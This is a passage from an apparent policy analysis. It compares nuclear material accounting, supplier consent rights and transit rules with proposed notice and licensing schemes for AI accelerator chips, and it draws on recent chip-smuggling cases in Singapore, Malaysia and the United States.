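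The Vermont Yankee and Humboldt Bay plants also reported missing fuel, although Vermont Yankee later found its pieces. In 2005 the GAO, Congress's audit agency, recommended specific rules for loose rods and fragments. According to Nuclear Engineering International, the GAO found that inspectors often could not confirm that containers labelled as holding loose rods held them. In its instructions for Form 741, the NRC now tells companies to identify loose rods by their own numbers.

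AI servers are much easier to take apart than fuel assemblies. A technician might remove a board carrying several accelerators from a rack in Johor to repair a server in Cyberjaya. A register that listed only racks would not show the move. If it listed each accelerator, software could detect such moves by reading serial numbers from running machines and comparing them with the register.

Spares are harder to check because they are not switched on. Staff may forget a failed accelerator in a cupboard when they update the records, just as they may forget a loose fuel rod in a storage pool. Each site should keep a separate list of spares, failed chips and chips awaiting disposal, and inspectors should open some of the boxes.

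A repair can also change the serial number. If the workshop sends back 20 replacements instead of the original chips, the report should pair each old number with the new one. Otherwise the register would list the original chips as unreturned and the replacements as having no recorded origin.

Reporting every repair separately could become tedious. Under the European Commission's guidelines, a plant that sends a small sample to its laboratory every day can report one shipment of 30 items at the end of the month, with an explanation, instead of 30 shipments of one item. A data center could report repairs the same way if it attached the serial numbers and dates. This arrangement should not cover sales, because a month's delay would give a buyer time to resell the chips.

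The rules need to specify who reports moves of leased equipment. The US Department of Energy requires companies that hold its leased nuclear material to report receipts, transfers and stock changes. A similar rule for chips would make the data center report, since a leasing company in another city may not know that a rack has moved. Some data centers only rent space to tenants, who own and run the servers. In those cases, the rules should make one party responsible for reporting and require the other to give it the information it needs. The EU regulation makes local management responsible when a company outside the EU controls a nuclear installation. The same approach would work for a foreign cloud company's data center.

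Ownership can also change without a rack moving, for example if the company sells it to a bank and leases it back. Form 741 has codes for a comparable case, in which companies move no uranium but exchange the conditions that supplier countries attach to it. A chip register could use a similar code for changes of owner, so that inspectors don't look for a shipment that never took place.

### Are internal moves too sensitive to report?

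A company could reasonably object that its internal moves are more sensitive than its sales. The buyer already knows about a sale, but perhaps only the company's own staff and a freight company know when it moves eight racks from Johor to Cyberjaya. A competitor who saw the report might guess that the Johor site had lost a large customer or that the Cyberjaya site was preparing for a big training run.

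Nuclear regulators have some protections for such information. The NRC treats unclassified Form 741 reports as proprietary, and companies can ask it to withhold them from the public. Anyone receiving a copy must first be verified as a qualified recipient. The shipping date for spent fuel stays protected until 10 days after the shipment, or the last one in a series, has arrived. In the EU, a carrier's receipt can use a code instead of a description of the material if security requires it, provided the code can be traced to the sender's and receiver's records.

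These protections mainly guard against competitors and thieves. A company might worry more about the governments that receive its reports, especially if foreign officials could see them through an international body. The national regulator could therefore keep the detailed reports and send the international body only each site's total. International inspectors would then ask for the serial numbers when they arrived for a count. This would reveal less, but a dishonest regulator could help a company adjust its list before each visit. The international body could guard against that by holding a sealed or encrypted copy of each month's list and opening it only during an inspection.

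As with sales, a report filed after a move reveals less than advance notice does. If the rules require advance notice only for chips going to undeclared sites, the company has to disclose its plans early only when a buyer or repair workshop already knows them.

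## Notice compared with prior consent and retransfer rights

An owner who only has to report a move still decides whether to make it, while a prior consent rule lets a government refuse. Nuclear suppliers keep this power over material they sold years ago, and the United States claims a similar power over AI chips that foreign companies already own.

### What a nuclear supplier keeps after delivery

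American companies can export reactors and reactor fuel only to countries that have a nuclear cooperation agreement with the United States. Section 123 of the Atomic Energy Act sets nine conditions for agreements with countries that have no nuclear weapons (Kerr and Nikitin, *Nuclear Cooperation with Other Countries*, 2026). The recipient needs American approval before it passes the material to another country, enriches or reprocesses it, or stores plutonium or highly enriched uranium from the United States. (Reprocessing separates plutonium and leftover uranium from spent fuel.) If the recipient explodes a nuclear device or ends its IAEA safeguards, the United States can demand the material back.

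The current agreement with South Korea took effect in November 2015, initially for 20 years. Countryman (2015), testifying for the State Department, told senators that it gives the United States consent rights over storage, retransfer, enrichment and reprocessing. If the South Korean factory made its 24 fuel assemblies from uranium enriched in the United States, South Korea would have to notify the IAEA, which cannot refuse, and get US approval before selling them to the Emirates.

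The consent rights are reciprocal, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-Republic of Korea Nuclear Cooperation Agreement*. In practice they probably constrain South Korea more, because it is the one buying enriched uranium.

If South Korea shipped the fuel without asking, the United States could not easily stop the ship. But if the president determined that South Korea had materially violated the agreement, American law would require the United States to stop nuclear exports to South Korea, unless the president waived the penalty. The strength of the consent right therefore depends on how much South Korea needs future American nuclear exports.

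The Nuclear Suppliers Group, in which supplier governments coordinate their export rules, requires less. Its *Guidelines for Nuclear Transfers* (2023) require a recipient to promise that any later recipient will give the same assurances it gave. The original supplier must consent only to some retransfers, including those of heavy water, weapons-usable material, and plants for enrichment or reprocessing. It must also consent if the country passing the item on does not require comprehensive safeguards of its own customers. South Korea belongs to the group, and fuel enriched to 4 percent is not weapons-usable as it stands, so the guidelines would presumably allow the sale to the Emirates on assurances alone.

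The guidelines are not legally binding. Each government applies them through national law and makes its own licensing decisions, according to the group's account in the IAEA's *Communication Received from the Permanent Mission of the Argentine Republic* (2026).

AI chips have more in common with dual-use equipment than with reactor fuel. An older text of the Nuclear Suppliers Group's *Guidelines for Transfers of Nuclear-Related Dual-Use Equipment, Materials, Software, and Related Technology* asks for a promise to get the supplier's consent before retransfer, but only if the buyer's country does not follow the guidelines. A chip supplier could similarly waive its consent right for countries with effective chip controls of their own. The waiver would give Malaysia a reason to add AI chips to its control list.

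### Approval case by case and in advance

In 2025 Australia needed American approval to send spent fuel from its OPAL research reactor to France for reprocessing, because the uranium was subject to American conditions. The National Nuclear Security Administration's *Proposed Subsequent Arrangement* (2025) describes 186 fuel assemblies containing about 425 kilograms of uranium and 4 kilograms of plutonium, half the amount of plutonium that the IAEA treats as significant. The approval names the reprocessing plant and its operator, Orano, which would own the recovered material. Orano would have to either use the plutonium in fuel for civilian power stations in the European Union or dispose of it on terms acceptable to the United States.

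An American official signed the approval on 30 April, and the government published it on 8 May. It could take effect on 23 May at the earliest, and only after Congress had been given 15 days of session to consider it. These weeks came on top of the time officials spent reviewing the request. If one of the agencies involved thinks a transfer might contribute significantly to proliferation, the State Department must also write an assessment within 60 days. Apperley (2025) reports that a shipment of OPAL's spent fuel left for France on 3–4 September.

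The approval covered only those 186 assemblies. The National Nuclear Security Administration (2018) had dealt separately with an earlier batch of 236 assemblies going from the same reactor to the same plant. Individual approvals are tolerable for a research reactor that ships spent fuel every few years.

Japan had a large nuclear power industry and needed a faster process. In August 1978 the US Department of Energy told Congress that Japan wanted to send spent fuel to the United Kingdom for reprocessing. For the next ten years the United States and Japan made similar arrangements one at a time. In 1988 they replaced these with advance consent, which let Japan send spent fuel to Europe for 30 years. A second 30-year consent covered shipping the separated plutonium back to Japan by sea.

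Later advance consents vary with the customer:

| Recipient | What the United States has approved in advance | What still needs separate approval |
|---|---|---|
| South Korea | Sending spent fuel to France or the United Kingdom for reprocessing | Bringing the recovered plutonium home |
| Taiwan | Sending spent fuel abroad for reprocessing | Nothing, because the recovered material may not return |
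| India | Reprocessing at home in two new facilities under IAEA safeguards | Reprocessing in any further facility |

The South Korean and Taiwanese terms come from Burnie's *United States grants advance consents rights to Korea for overseas reprocessing* (2015). South Korea also received consent to produce medical radioisotopes and examine used fuel rods, according to U.S. Indo-Pacific Command. In each case the United States approved an activity, a place or both, and kept its veto over everything else.

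Advance consent makes a licence work much like a notice. The United States could, for example, approve five years of transfers among twelve named data centers in Malaysia and Singapore. An owner moving accelerators between them would only have to report the serial numbers. Selling to anyone else would still require a licence.

### Tracking obligations on mixed uranium

A supplier can use its consent rights only if it knows which material they cover. Regulators call a supplier's conditions "obligations", and material can carry obligations to several countries at once. Australian, Canadian and American uranium may mix in the same plant, after which nobody can separate it by origin.

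Regulators therefore track quantities. *The International Nuclear Fuel Cycle*, from Australia's foreign ministry (DFAT), sets out two accounting principles. Under equivalence, when Australian uranium can no longer be distinguished in a mixture, an equal quantity of the mixture becomes Australian-obligated, and nobody may substitute material of lower quality. Under proportionality, if 60 percent of what goes into a process is Australian-obligated, so is 60 percent of what comes out.

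Suppose an American plant enriched the 10 tonnes of uranium in the South Korean fuel to 4 percent and left depleted uranium at 0.25 percent. Natural uranium contains 0.711 percent uranium-235, so the plant needed:

10 × (4 − 0.25) ÷ (0.711 − 0.25) ≈ 81.3 tonnes of natural uranium

Suppose also that 60 percent of this came from Australia, that the rest carried no obligations, and that the fuel will contain 100 kilograms of plutonium when it leaves the reactor.

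| Material | Total | Australian-obligated | US-obligated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fuel sent to South Korea | 10 tonnes | 6 tonnes | 10 tonnes |
| Plutonium in the spent fuel | 100 kilograms | 60 kilograms | 100 kilograms |
| Depleted uranium left at the American plant | 71.3 tonnes | 42.8 tonnes | None, because it was never exported |

All the fuel is US-obligated because it came from the United States under the cooperation agreement, and 6 tonnes are also Australian-obligated. To sell it to the Emirates, South Korea would need American consent for the whole consignment. It would also need Australian consent for the 6 tonnes if its agreement with Australia contained a similar right. South Korea couldn't avoid asking Australia by shipping only some of the assemblies, because each one is counted as 60 percent Australian-obligated.

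The obligations also bind the United States. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Restrictions on the use of Australian-obligated source material* prohibits military use of this material, including in depleted uranium munitions, so the American plant could not sell its 42.8 tonnes to a munitions maker.

Companies can also swap obligations between two stocks of material without moving either. The Parliament of Australia's *Obligation Exchanges* records an old dispute over whether Euratom had used swaps to launder South African uranium, as critics alleged. Some of the uranium involved had been enriched above 20 percent, which required Australian consent. The minister responsible, John Kerin, replied that after the exchange this uranium was under American safeguards and an equivalent amount remained under Australian ones. The swap changed which uranium was subject to Australian conditions, but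 not the amount.

The records keep growing because obligations last as long as the material does. At the end of 2023, Australia's safeguards office, ASNO, was tracking 238,741 tonnes of Australian-obligated material abroad, 63 percent of it depleted uranium. Partner governments report to ASNO every year. The work is labour-intensive, so ASNO is introducing a common template. Australian companies holding other countries' material must file ASNO's *Bilateral Obligation Report* twice a year, with a separate form for each country and type of material.

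Tracking obligations on AI chips would be simpler, because accelerators don't mix. A register could list, beside each serial number, the governments whose approval the owner needs before selling. Swapping obligations between chips would be unnecessary, and the rules should prohibit it, since an owner could use a swap to move an obligation from a chip it wanted to sell to one it meant to keep. The number of claims would be a harder problem, because an accelerator can contain parts from several countries. If each country required approval for its resale, one rack could need three or four approvals.

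### American approval to move chips already bought

A Malaysian company that owns the rack of 72 accelerators outright may still need a US licence to sell it, depending on the buyer. If the rack will not serve Chinese customers, the November 2026 rule would apply as follows.

| What the owner wants to do | Does it need a US licence? |
|---|---|
| Move the rack to another of its own Malaysian buildings | Generally not, because the user and the use stay the same |
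| Sell it to another Malaysian company | Yes, because this is an in-country transfer |
| Sell it to an Indonesian company | Yes, because this is a reexport |
| Sell it to a qualifying American-headquartered company in Malaysia | No, but the sale must be reported |

Prior consent and retransfer rights cover some transactions that a notice rule would miss and leave out some that it would catch. For example, an inspector trying to find a rack of chips would need to know if it had moved between buildings, but a licensing officer worried about who controls the chips might not.

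Morrison Foerster explains that the part of the rule restricting computing for Chinese customers applies to whoever holds the chips, whether or not they took part in the original transaction. A Malaysian company that bought its accelerators second-hand and never dealt with an American seller could therefore need a licence to change how it uses them. BIS can't remove chips already installed, so existing data centers that fail to get a required licence would "face future export restrictions", much as a nuclear customer would if it broke its agreement.

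Companies have reason to object to rules that change after they have bought the chips. Morrison Foerster calls some of BIS's assertions about the legal status of earlier remote-access deployments "contestable". South Korea's government at least negotiated the American conditions on its fuel and knew them before the next delivery. Malaysia had not agreed to a comparable treaty for chips, and the United States changed the conditions on its own.

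The rule also favours American buyers over local ones, which could lower the price the Malaysian owner gets. A bank that lent against the chips might need American permission to sell them after a default, which would make them worse collateral.

BIS's best answer is that front companies can easily get around controls that cover only the first sale. In-country licensing makes it illegal for them to resell chips without American approval. Buyers of American chips have also long had reason to expect reexport controls. These are good arguments for controlling resale, but weaker ones for imposing new conditions on existing uses at short notice.

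Governments and companies have sometimes objected successfully to export controls. According to Morrison Foerster, US partners and allies joined industry in protesting the AI Diffusion Rule before the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule.

### Notice and consent compared

| | Notice | Case-by-case consent | Advance consent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power to stop a transfer | None, though a national government may have its own | The supplier can refuse | The supplier can refuse transfers outside the approved terms |
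| Speed | A fixed wait, or none | Depends on the review | Quick for approved transfers, but slow to negotiate |
| Burden | A form for each transfer | An application and a review for each transfer | Heavy at the start, then light |
| Intrusion on sovereignty | An outside authority learns about the transfer | A foreign government can overrule the owner | The same, but less often |
| Who controls the information | Whoever receives the notice, possibly an international body | Mainly the supplier government | Mainly the supplier government |

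Rivals can agree on notice more easily than on consent rights. The United States and China are unlikely to give each other a veto over where they put their own chips, but both already notify the OPCW of Schedule 1 transfers and have promised to tell the IAEA about nuclear exports. Both can accept the same duty to notify, and notice does not require either to depend on the other for supplies. A notice system would also keep working if buyers found another source of chips, whereas a supplier's consent rights would lose much of their force.

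Reporting can still be contentious. Australia and India signed a nuclear cooperation agreement in 2014, but The Tribune's *Why did Australia wait over a decade to supply uranium to India* reports that disagreements over reporting kept them from putting it into effect. The governments settled these after nearly two years of intensive talks and signed the necessary arrangement only in July 2026, according to World Nuclear News' *Australia agrees to export uranium to India* (2026). India would have been reporting to its supplier, and a government might be more willing to report to an international body that treats every member alike.

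If an inspectorate learns from a notice that a rack is going to a front company but nobody has the power to stop the sale, the chips will leave and may be impossible to recover. A supplier with a right of prior consent can refuse the transfer, and it may not have to do so often. According to the Nuclear Suppliers Group's account in the IAEA document, members have refused listed items to few parties to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and almost all refusals concerned states with unsafeguarded nuclear programmes. However, the suppliers wrote this account themselves, and it leaves out buyers who never applied because they expected a refusal.

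Consent requirements can restrict even a close ally, as they did South Korea. *S. Korea, US ratify new civilian nuclear pact* (2015) reports that South Korea wanted to enrich uranium and reprocess spent fuel to improve its energy security and manage its waste, but the United States opposed this. The negotiations took more than four years. Burnie notes that South Koreans had long asked why they should not have the same reprocessing rights as Japan. A supplier that decides customer by customer will keep facing this question. The CWC avoids it for Schedule 1 chemicals by banning all member states from retransferring them to third states.

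A supplier can also withhold cooperation for reasons that have little to do with a particular shipment. Congress approved a nuclear agreement with China in 1985 but barred export licences until the president had certified that China would use the items peacefully. Congress suspended cooperation after the Tiananmen Square crackdown, and the agreement could not operate until March 1998. A 2010 sanctions law could also block one company's purchase because of another's conduct. Under that law, the United States may not approve nuclear retransfers to a country where it has sanctioned a company for certain nuclear dealings with Iran, unless the president grants a waiver or authorises the transfer individually.

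Commercial motives could matter more for chips. Used accelerators compete with new ones, so a supplier government might refuse resales to protect its own manufacturers while citing security. Such refusals would give buyers another reason to look for a different supplier.

The United States could reduce these objections by offering advance consent to countries that report their chip imports and allow inspections. Owners there could resell to approved buyers without waiting, and American officials would get records of later sales, which they now lack. Officials could still refuse other buyers, and the agreement could list the grounds for withdrawing consent.

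## Transit and transshipment states

A right of consent covers a named buyer in a named country, but the goods may spend days in another country on the way. Suppose the American rack flies to Singapore, where a freight company stores it for four days and then trucks it to a data center in Johor, Malaysia. Goods are in transit when they pass through one country on their way to another. The stop in Singapore is also a transshipment, because the rack moves from an aircraft to a truck there.

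When a rack of AI chips travels from the United States to Johor through Singapore, a rule that requires notice only from the sending and receiving governments may not cover Singapore. The inspectorate would learn when the rack left the United States and when it reached Johor. If it never arrived, the people most likely to know why would be a freight company and customs officers in Singapore, which would have no duty to report anything.

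Transshipment often takes place in a free zone, an area that customs law treats as outside the country for import duties. Companies can land, store, repack and reexport goods there duty-free, often with less paperwork than an ordinary import needs. This suits a port that depends on other countries' trade, but goods in a free zone may not appear in the host country's import figures, and they can change owner while there. A government can waive duty in a free zone and still require security reports, although the same officials may have little practice in doing both.

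### What the existing rules ask of the country in between

The Chemical Weapons Convention's notice rules for Schedule 1 chemicals do not mention transit states. For Schedule 2 and 3 chemicals, the guidelines that member states adopted in 2008 exclude transit from import and export totals. Transit here includes a change of vehicle and temporary storage for that purpose. Without this exclusion, a tonne of triethanolamine going from Germany to Australia through Singapore would count in Singapore's totals as both an import and an export. A transit state must still enforce the ban on chemical weapons within its territory, but the convention does not require anyone to tell it what is passing through.

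INFCIRC/153 also leaves responsibility with the exporter or the importer throughout the journey, even if the ship flies another country's flag. If the South Korean fuel stopped in Singapore on its way to the Emirates, Singapore would not report it to the IAEA. This works reasonably well for reactor fuel, because the exporting and importing governments both expect to account for the same numbered assemblies.

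Security Council Resolution 1540, adopted in April 2004, is the only one of the three that deals directly with transit states. It requires every member of the United Nations to maintain "appropriate effective" controls on the export, transit, transshipment and reexport of materials related to nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, along with border controls, end-user controls and penalties. The controls must also cover services such as financing and transport. However, the resolution does not require governments to send or receive notices of shipments. A transit state could therefore comply in full and have all the powers it needs to stop a shipment, but have no way of knowing which one to stop.

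The resolution probably provides little basis for controlling AI chips. Its definition of related materials includes items on national control lists that could be used to design or make these weapons. A powerful computer could arguably qualify, but it would be much harder to argue that the definition covers a rack of chips bound for a company that wants to train a chatbot.

### The Khan network and the BBC China

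Resolution 1540 was partly a response to the network run by Abdul Qadeer Khan, the metallurgist who had led Pakistan's uranium enrichment programme. The network sold enrichment technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea, and much of its trade went through Dubai. Malaysian police reported in February 2004 that Khan's associate, the Dubai-based businessman B. S. A. Tahir, had arranged for two containers of used centrifuge units to go from Pakistan to Iran through Dubai in the mid-1990s.

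The network ordered centrifuge components for Libya from a Malaysian company, Scomi Precision Engineering. The company sent four consignments to a trading firm in Dubai between December 2002 and August 2003, and said it had thought the parts were for the oil and gas industry. Its shipping papers seem to have accurately recorded machined parts going from Malaysia to a firm in Dubai, but they did not mention Libya.

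In the autumn of 2003 the BBC China, a German-owned cargo ship, was carrying centrifuge parts from Dubai to Libya. The cargo papers described them as used machine parts, but American and British intelligence agencies had penetrated the network supplying them and knew what was on board. At the request of the American and British governments, Germany asked the ship's owner to divert it to Taranto in Italy, where officials removed five containers in early October. They missed another container of centrifuge parts, which reached Libya in March 2004, three months after Libya had renounced its weapons programme. An inspectorate that has only forms to work from should not expect to do better than searchers who had good intelligence and access to the ship.

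Safeguards notices could not have exposed this trade, because centrifuge parts are not nuclear material. Reports under the Additional Protocol do cover such parts, but neither Malaysia nor the Emirates had a Protocol in force at the time. If Malaysia had been reporting these exports, a large order from a trading firm in Dubai would have looked very odd, because the Emirates had no enrichment plant. That warning would have depended on the manufacturer describing the parts correctly. If it believed they were for oil wells, it would have filed no report.

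Confirmation of arrival would not have helped either, because the Dubai firm did receive the parts and could have truthfully said so. A transit report might have helped more if someone could link the goods leaving Dubai to those that had arrived from Malaysia. Each description was unremarkable on its own, but an analyst who had both might have asked why newly machined components were now described as used machine parts. The Emirates also had no dedicated export control law until 2007.

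### Servers sent to Malaysia through Singapore

Singapore began investigating server shipments through its territory because of an anonymous tip-off, not a customs record. According to the Ministry of Home Affairs' *Transcript of Media Conference With Mr K Shanmugam* (2025), Dell and Super Micro supplied the servers to companies in Singapore, which sent them on to Malaysia. Shanmugam, the home affairs minister, said customs documents might have given a false final destination. He did not know whether the servers had stayed in Malaysia, because "we have no visibility beyond our borders". Singapore asked the United States and Malaysia for information, and Malaysia's trade ministry also began looking into the allegation, according to The Star's *Miti investigating allegation Nvidia's AI chips moved to Malaysia from Singapore* (2025).

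The criminal charges mainly concern what the buyers told their suppliers. Chua (2026), in *Nvidia chips case*, reports that three executives of the Aperia Group allegedly conspired to mislead Dell, Super Micro and Asus between November 2023 and February 2025 by claiming that an Aperia company would be the end user. Prosecutors also charged three Aperia companies and a fourth firm, Luxuriate Your Life. A man linked to the fourth firm allegedly told Super Micro that the firm would keep the servers and lease them out. The police have seized or frozen assets worth about 56 million Singapore dollars, and a bungalow accounts for nearly all of that value.

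In November 2026 prosecutors charged a fifth person, Shi Bingzhe. The 41 charges allege that he consented to money laundering by two companies of which he was a key officer, according to CNA's *Fifth person charged in Singapore over alleged fraud conspiracy* (2026). The companies purportedly bought 917 servers from Aperia International in 41 transactions, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips fraud* (2026). If each server held eight H100s, the total would be 7,336 accelerators, or about 116 million TPP. The average transaction would be 2.8 million TPP, so a threshold of 12 million TPP per transaction might have missed every one.

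Advance notice from the suppliers would probably not have raised a flag in this case. Dell would have named the Singapore buyer as the end user, because that is what the buyer allegedly told it, and the buyer could truthfully have confirmed delivery. A report of the onward shipment would have been more useful, because it would have shown servers with a declared end user in Singapore leaving for Malaysia. Anyone with both records and the serial numbers could have seen the contradiction. The buyer could have given a false reason for the shipment, such as a lease to a Malaysian customer, but officials would then have had an address in Malaysia to check.

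### Megaspeed

Megaspeed, a cloud company incorporated in Singapore, bought at least $4.6 billion worth of Nvidia servers. Grunewald (2026) writes in *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* that the company rented computing to Alibaba and other Chinese companies, and that some of its chips may also have been smuggled into China. Megaspeed has denied wrongdoing.

The United States and Singapore investigated Megaspeed separately. EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026) reports that the US Commerce Department opened an inquiry in 2024 and asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025. Singapore began its investigation in February 2025. The Ministry of Home Affairs states in *Singapore’s Investigations into Alice Huang (Huang Le) and Megaspeed International Pte Ltd* (2026) that Singapore first learned of the American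 interest on 24 June 2025, when BIS officials came to check on Megaspeed's shipments. The police interviewed the company's chief executive, Alice Huang, the same day.

The servers had gone through Singapore to Malaysia without entering the Singapore market. The police wanted to know whether the servers had then gone elsewhere, contrary to the declarations. They could not tell from the declarations alone and needed records from the country of origin and the destinations. The Ministry says that Super Micro gave limited cooperation and that repeated requests to the US Justice Department and the FBI since September 2025 had brought little help.

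In February 2026 Singapore concluded that it had too little evidence that Huang had committed an offence over the declarations. It issued her a stern warning for knowingly giving the police inaccurate information about her role, and barred her from returning. Singapore is still investigating the company and six other people, but none of the six has been in the country since the investigation began.

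In November 2026 the Commerce Department put Megaspeed and six other companies on its Entity List, so suppliers need a licence to send them American technology. Officials will presume against granting these licences, according to Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026). The department cited the "significant risk of these entities being or becoming involved" in diversion, as quoted in *US blacklists Megaspeed, targeting firm central to Nvidia crisis* (2026), so the listing is not a finding that Megaspeed diverted any chips.

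Advance notices sent to both governments would have shown how much one company was buying. At the $40,000 per accelerator assumed earlier, $4.6 billion would pay for up to 115,000 of them. An unusually large total would not have proved anything, but it would have given the governments a reason to investigate. Serial numbers would have given the Singapore police the records they have spent more than a year requesting. If Malaysia had confirmed that the servers arrived, the remaining question would have been what happened to them afterwards. However, false confirmations could have hidden an onward shipment until somebody visited the building.

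None of these reports would have revealed the rentals, because the chips do not move when a Chinese customer logs in.

There is also a case for sending notices to more than one authority, because if one ministry holds the only copy of the records, outsiders have to rely on its account of how it used them. Senior House Democrats, for example, have asked the Commerce Department whether Nvidia contacted investigators and whether officials halted their inquiry or handed it to the Justice Department. EconoTimes reports that the Justice Department's statement alleged no wrongdoing by Nvidia or Commerce officials.

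### The American prosecutions

*Prosecutors Map Nvidia's Smuggling Route to China* (Dennis, 2026) finds a common pattern of shell companies and false paperwork in four federal cases since 2025. The main American cases are at different stages, and only a conviction or guilty plea establishes what a defendant did.

| Case | Legal stage | Goods involved |
|---|---|---|
| Hao Global and its owner, Texas | Guilty pleas in October 2025 | At least $160 million of H100s and H200s, exported or nearly exported |
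| Two Chinese nationals, California | Charged in August 2025 | Allegedly tens of millions of dollars of chips |
| Four people, Florida | Indicted in November 2025 | Allegedly 400 A100s sent to China, and two further orders that investigators stopped |
| Three men linked to Super Micro, New York | Charged in 2026 | Servers allegedly worth at least $510 million sent to China in a few weeks of 2025 |

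The California arrests mentioned in GamersNexus' *THE NVIDIA AI GPU BLACK MARKET* (2025) are the best evidence for confirming that shipments arrive. According to the criminal complaint, an invoice for more than $28 million named a customer in Singapore. An American export control officer there could not establish that the chips had arrived, and found no such company at the address. Singapore's government could have checked the address within days if it had been asked to confirm the delivery. Confirmation from the customer would have been much less reliable, because whoever invented the customer could also have written its reply.

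Prosecutors in that case also allege that the money came from companies in Hong Kong and mainland China, not from the freight companies in Singapore and Malaysia that received the goods. A notice that omits the payer would not show this. Adding the payer to the form would be easy, but banks and leasing companies often pay for other people's servers for ordinary reasons.

In the Texas case, the defendants admitted to falsifying shipping paperwork. They were very unlikely to have filed an honest advance notice, and a transit officer who read their papers would have seen only the false description. A manufacturer's list of serial numbers could have helped by showing that controlled chips had gone to a buyer that could no longer show it still had them.

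The alleged Super Micro scheme would have been harder to detect from paperwork, because the stickers on the replica servers would have matched the notice and the confirmation. The Florida case allegedly involved shipments through Malaysia and planned shipments through Thailand. A transit report from Malaysia might have shown the 400 A100s leaving for China, but only if someone had correctly declared both the chips and their destination.

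### Why BIS named five countries

In its November 2026 rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security justified new licence requirements for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil by citing a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion", which it elsewhere calls "unacceptable". These are judgements about future shipments, not findings that each government tolerated smuggling. The Singapore and Malaysia cases help explain the concern about those two countries, and the Florida indictment mentions Thailand. None of the cases described here involves Brazil.

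Under the rule, governments that tolerate evasion also risk a lower status in the American export control system, and the foreign companies and people involved risk temporary export bans. The rule does not create a transit report. Under the general American export regulations, goods that pass through one country on the way to another count as an export to the final destination. A rack bound for Australia through Singapore is an export to Australia, so the new licence requirement for Singapore would not apply to it. American officials have to trust the declared destination, which is disputed in most of these cases.

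### How many chips have been diverted?

The published estimates measure different things, so nobody should average them.

| Source | Estimate | Method | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Juniewicz, at the research group Epoch AI | More than $3 billion through Malaysia in 2024–25 | Compares Chinese and Malaysian trade statistics | Some of the gap may have innocent causes |
| SemiAnalysis | More than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips | The firm's own data | Power has to be converted into chips |
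| Grunewald | Almost half of China's AI computing | Adds smuggled chips to chips used remotely | Many of these chips never entered China |
| Nvidia | "A drop in the bucket" | A company statement | No quantity, and an interest in the answer |

In *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, Juniewicz in effect matches the two countries' trade records. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. China's figures are probably more reliable, because the buyers had less reason to hide the goods from Chinese customs. GamersNexus observes that the market for these chips is legal in China.

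Differences in how countries record trade, rather than chip smuggling, could explain part of the $3.2 billion gap, although they would have to be unusually large to explain most of it. Customs services often record an import under the country that made the goods, so servers assembled in Malaysia and sold through Hong Kong could appear as Malaysian in one set of figures but not the other. Malaysia might also leave some free-zone trade out of its statistics. Like the yearly chemical totals, the figures show that something is wrong but do not identify the shipments involved.

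The 1.5-gigawatt figure comes from SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers the chip industry. Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026), in *No Red Flags*, repeat it from the firm's earlier article on the resignation of Nvidia's chief executive and attribute it to "our data". Tom's Hardware's *Mass smuggling of up to 1.5 million Nvidia AI GPUs* gives a number of chips as well, but SemiAnalysis states the figure as power. The conversion depends on how much electricity each accelerator uses, including its share of the server and the cooling:

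1.5 gigawatts ÷ 1 kilowatt = 1.5 million accelerators

1.5 gigawatts ÷ 1.5 kilowatts = 1 million accelerators

At $40,000 each, even the lower number would cost $40 billion, more than ten times the gap in the Malaysian statistics. Both estimates could be right, because SemiAnalysis's is not limited to one country's recorded trade over two years. But an official planning an inspectorate would hire a very different number of people depending on which estimate they used.

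Tom's Hardware's *Illegal Nvidia Blackwell Ultra B300 GPUs found inside state-owned China Telecom's network* reports Nvidia's view that smuggling is small relative to its total sales. Even if this is right, the quantity could still matter a great deal to Chinese developers. The court cases involve hundreds of millions of dollars, but they cannot establish the full scale of smuggling because prosecutors charge only what they can prove.

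### The hub states' position

Singapore does not enforce other countries' unilateral export controls. The Ministry of Home Affairs expects companies to take such controls into account, and prosecutes those that break Singapore law by lying. This is reasonable for a country that trades with both the United States and China, but it makes the offence depend on a false statement. If a company declared that it was sending servers to a buyer the United States had banned, Singapore might have no fraud to prosecute.

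Singapore also objects to being judged by the sales Nvidia bills there. Tan See Leng, then a trade minister, told Parliament in February 2025 that the products Nvidia physically delivered to Singapore made up less than 1 percent of the company's revenue. The rest of the sales billed to companies in Singapore involved no shipment into the country (AsiaOne). Counting chips by billing address would therefore place many in Singapore that were never there. A notice should give the physical destination and the billing address separately.

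Shanmugam argued more broadly that these shipments form a chain, and that each government can enforce only its own laws. The Megaspeed investigation supports his argument, since the records Singapore lacked were in other countries. AsiaOne's *Singapore investigating Nvidia-linked Megaspeed after US blacklisting* (2026) reports that Prime Minister Lawrence Wong promised to continue the investigation after the American listing. Malaysia has gone further on paper by extending its 30-day notice rule to transit and transshipment, but only where someone suspects a weapons-related use.

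Hub states have a commercial reason to be careful about imposing strict reporting rules. Singapore's port handled more than 41 million standard container units in 2024, most of them on their way elsewhere. If officials required a security report for each, they would receive over 100,000 a day, nearly all about goods of no security interest. Carriers could also move their business to a port with looser rules, so the first hub to impose a strict rule might lose trade without stopping any smuggling.

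A report limited to AI chips would cost far less. At the assumed price, a rack of 72 accelerators loses about $2,000 in value per day, so holding it for three days would cost its owner about $6,000 and might cause a missed delivery slot. That is tolerable for an occasional inspection, but not for every crate.

### What a transit report could contain

The exporter could list in its advance notice every country where workers will unload the crate, and the inspectorate could send each of those governments a copy. The freight company or free-zone operator would then report the crate's number and seal on arrival and departure. For the rack going through Singapore, this would mean two short messages, and nobody would have to open the crate.

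The rules should limit each stop to a fixed time, such as five days, instead of leaving a "significant" delay undefined as INFCIRC/153 does. If the rack reached Singapore on 2 April and had not left by 7 April, software would send the freight company a request for an explanation.

A shipment should stop counting as in transit when its recipient changes. Anyone who sold the rack while it was in the free zone would have to file a new notice, and the buyer would have to confirm receipt. The free zone would then work like a material balance area, with its own record of what came in and went out, even though customs collected no duty there.

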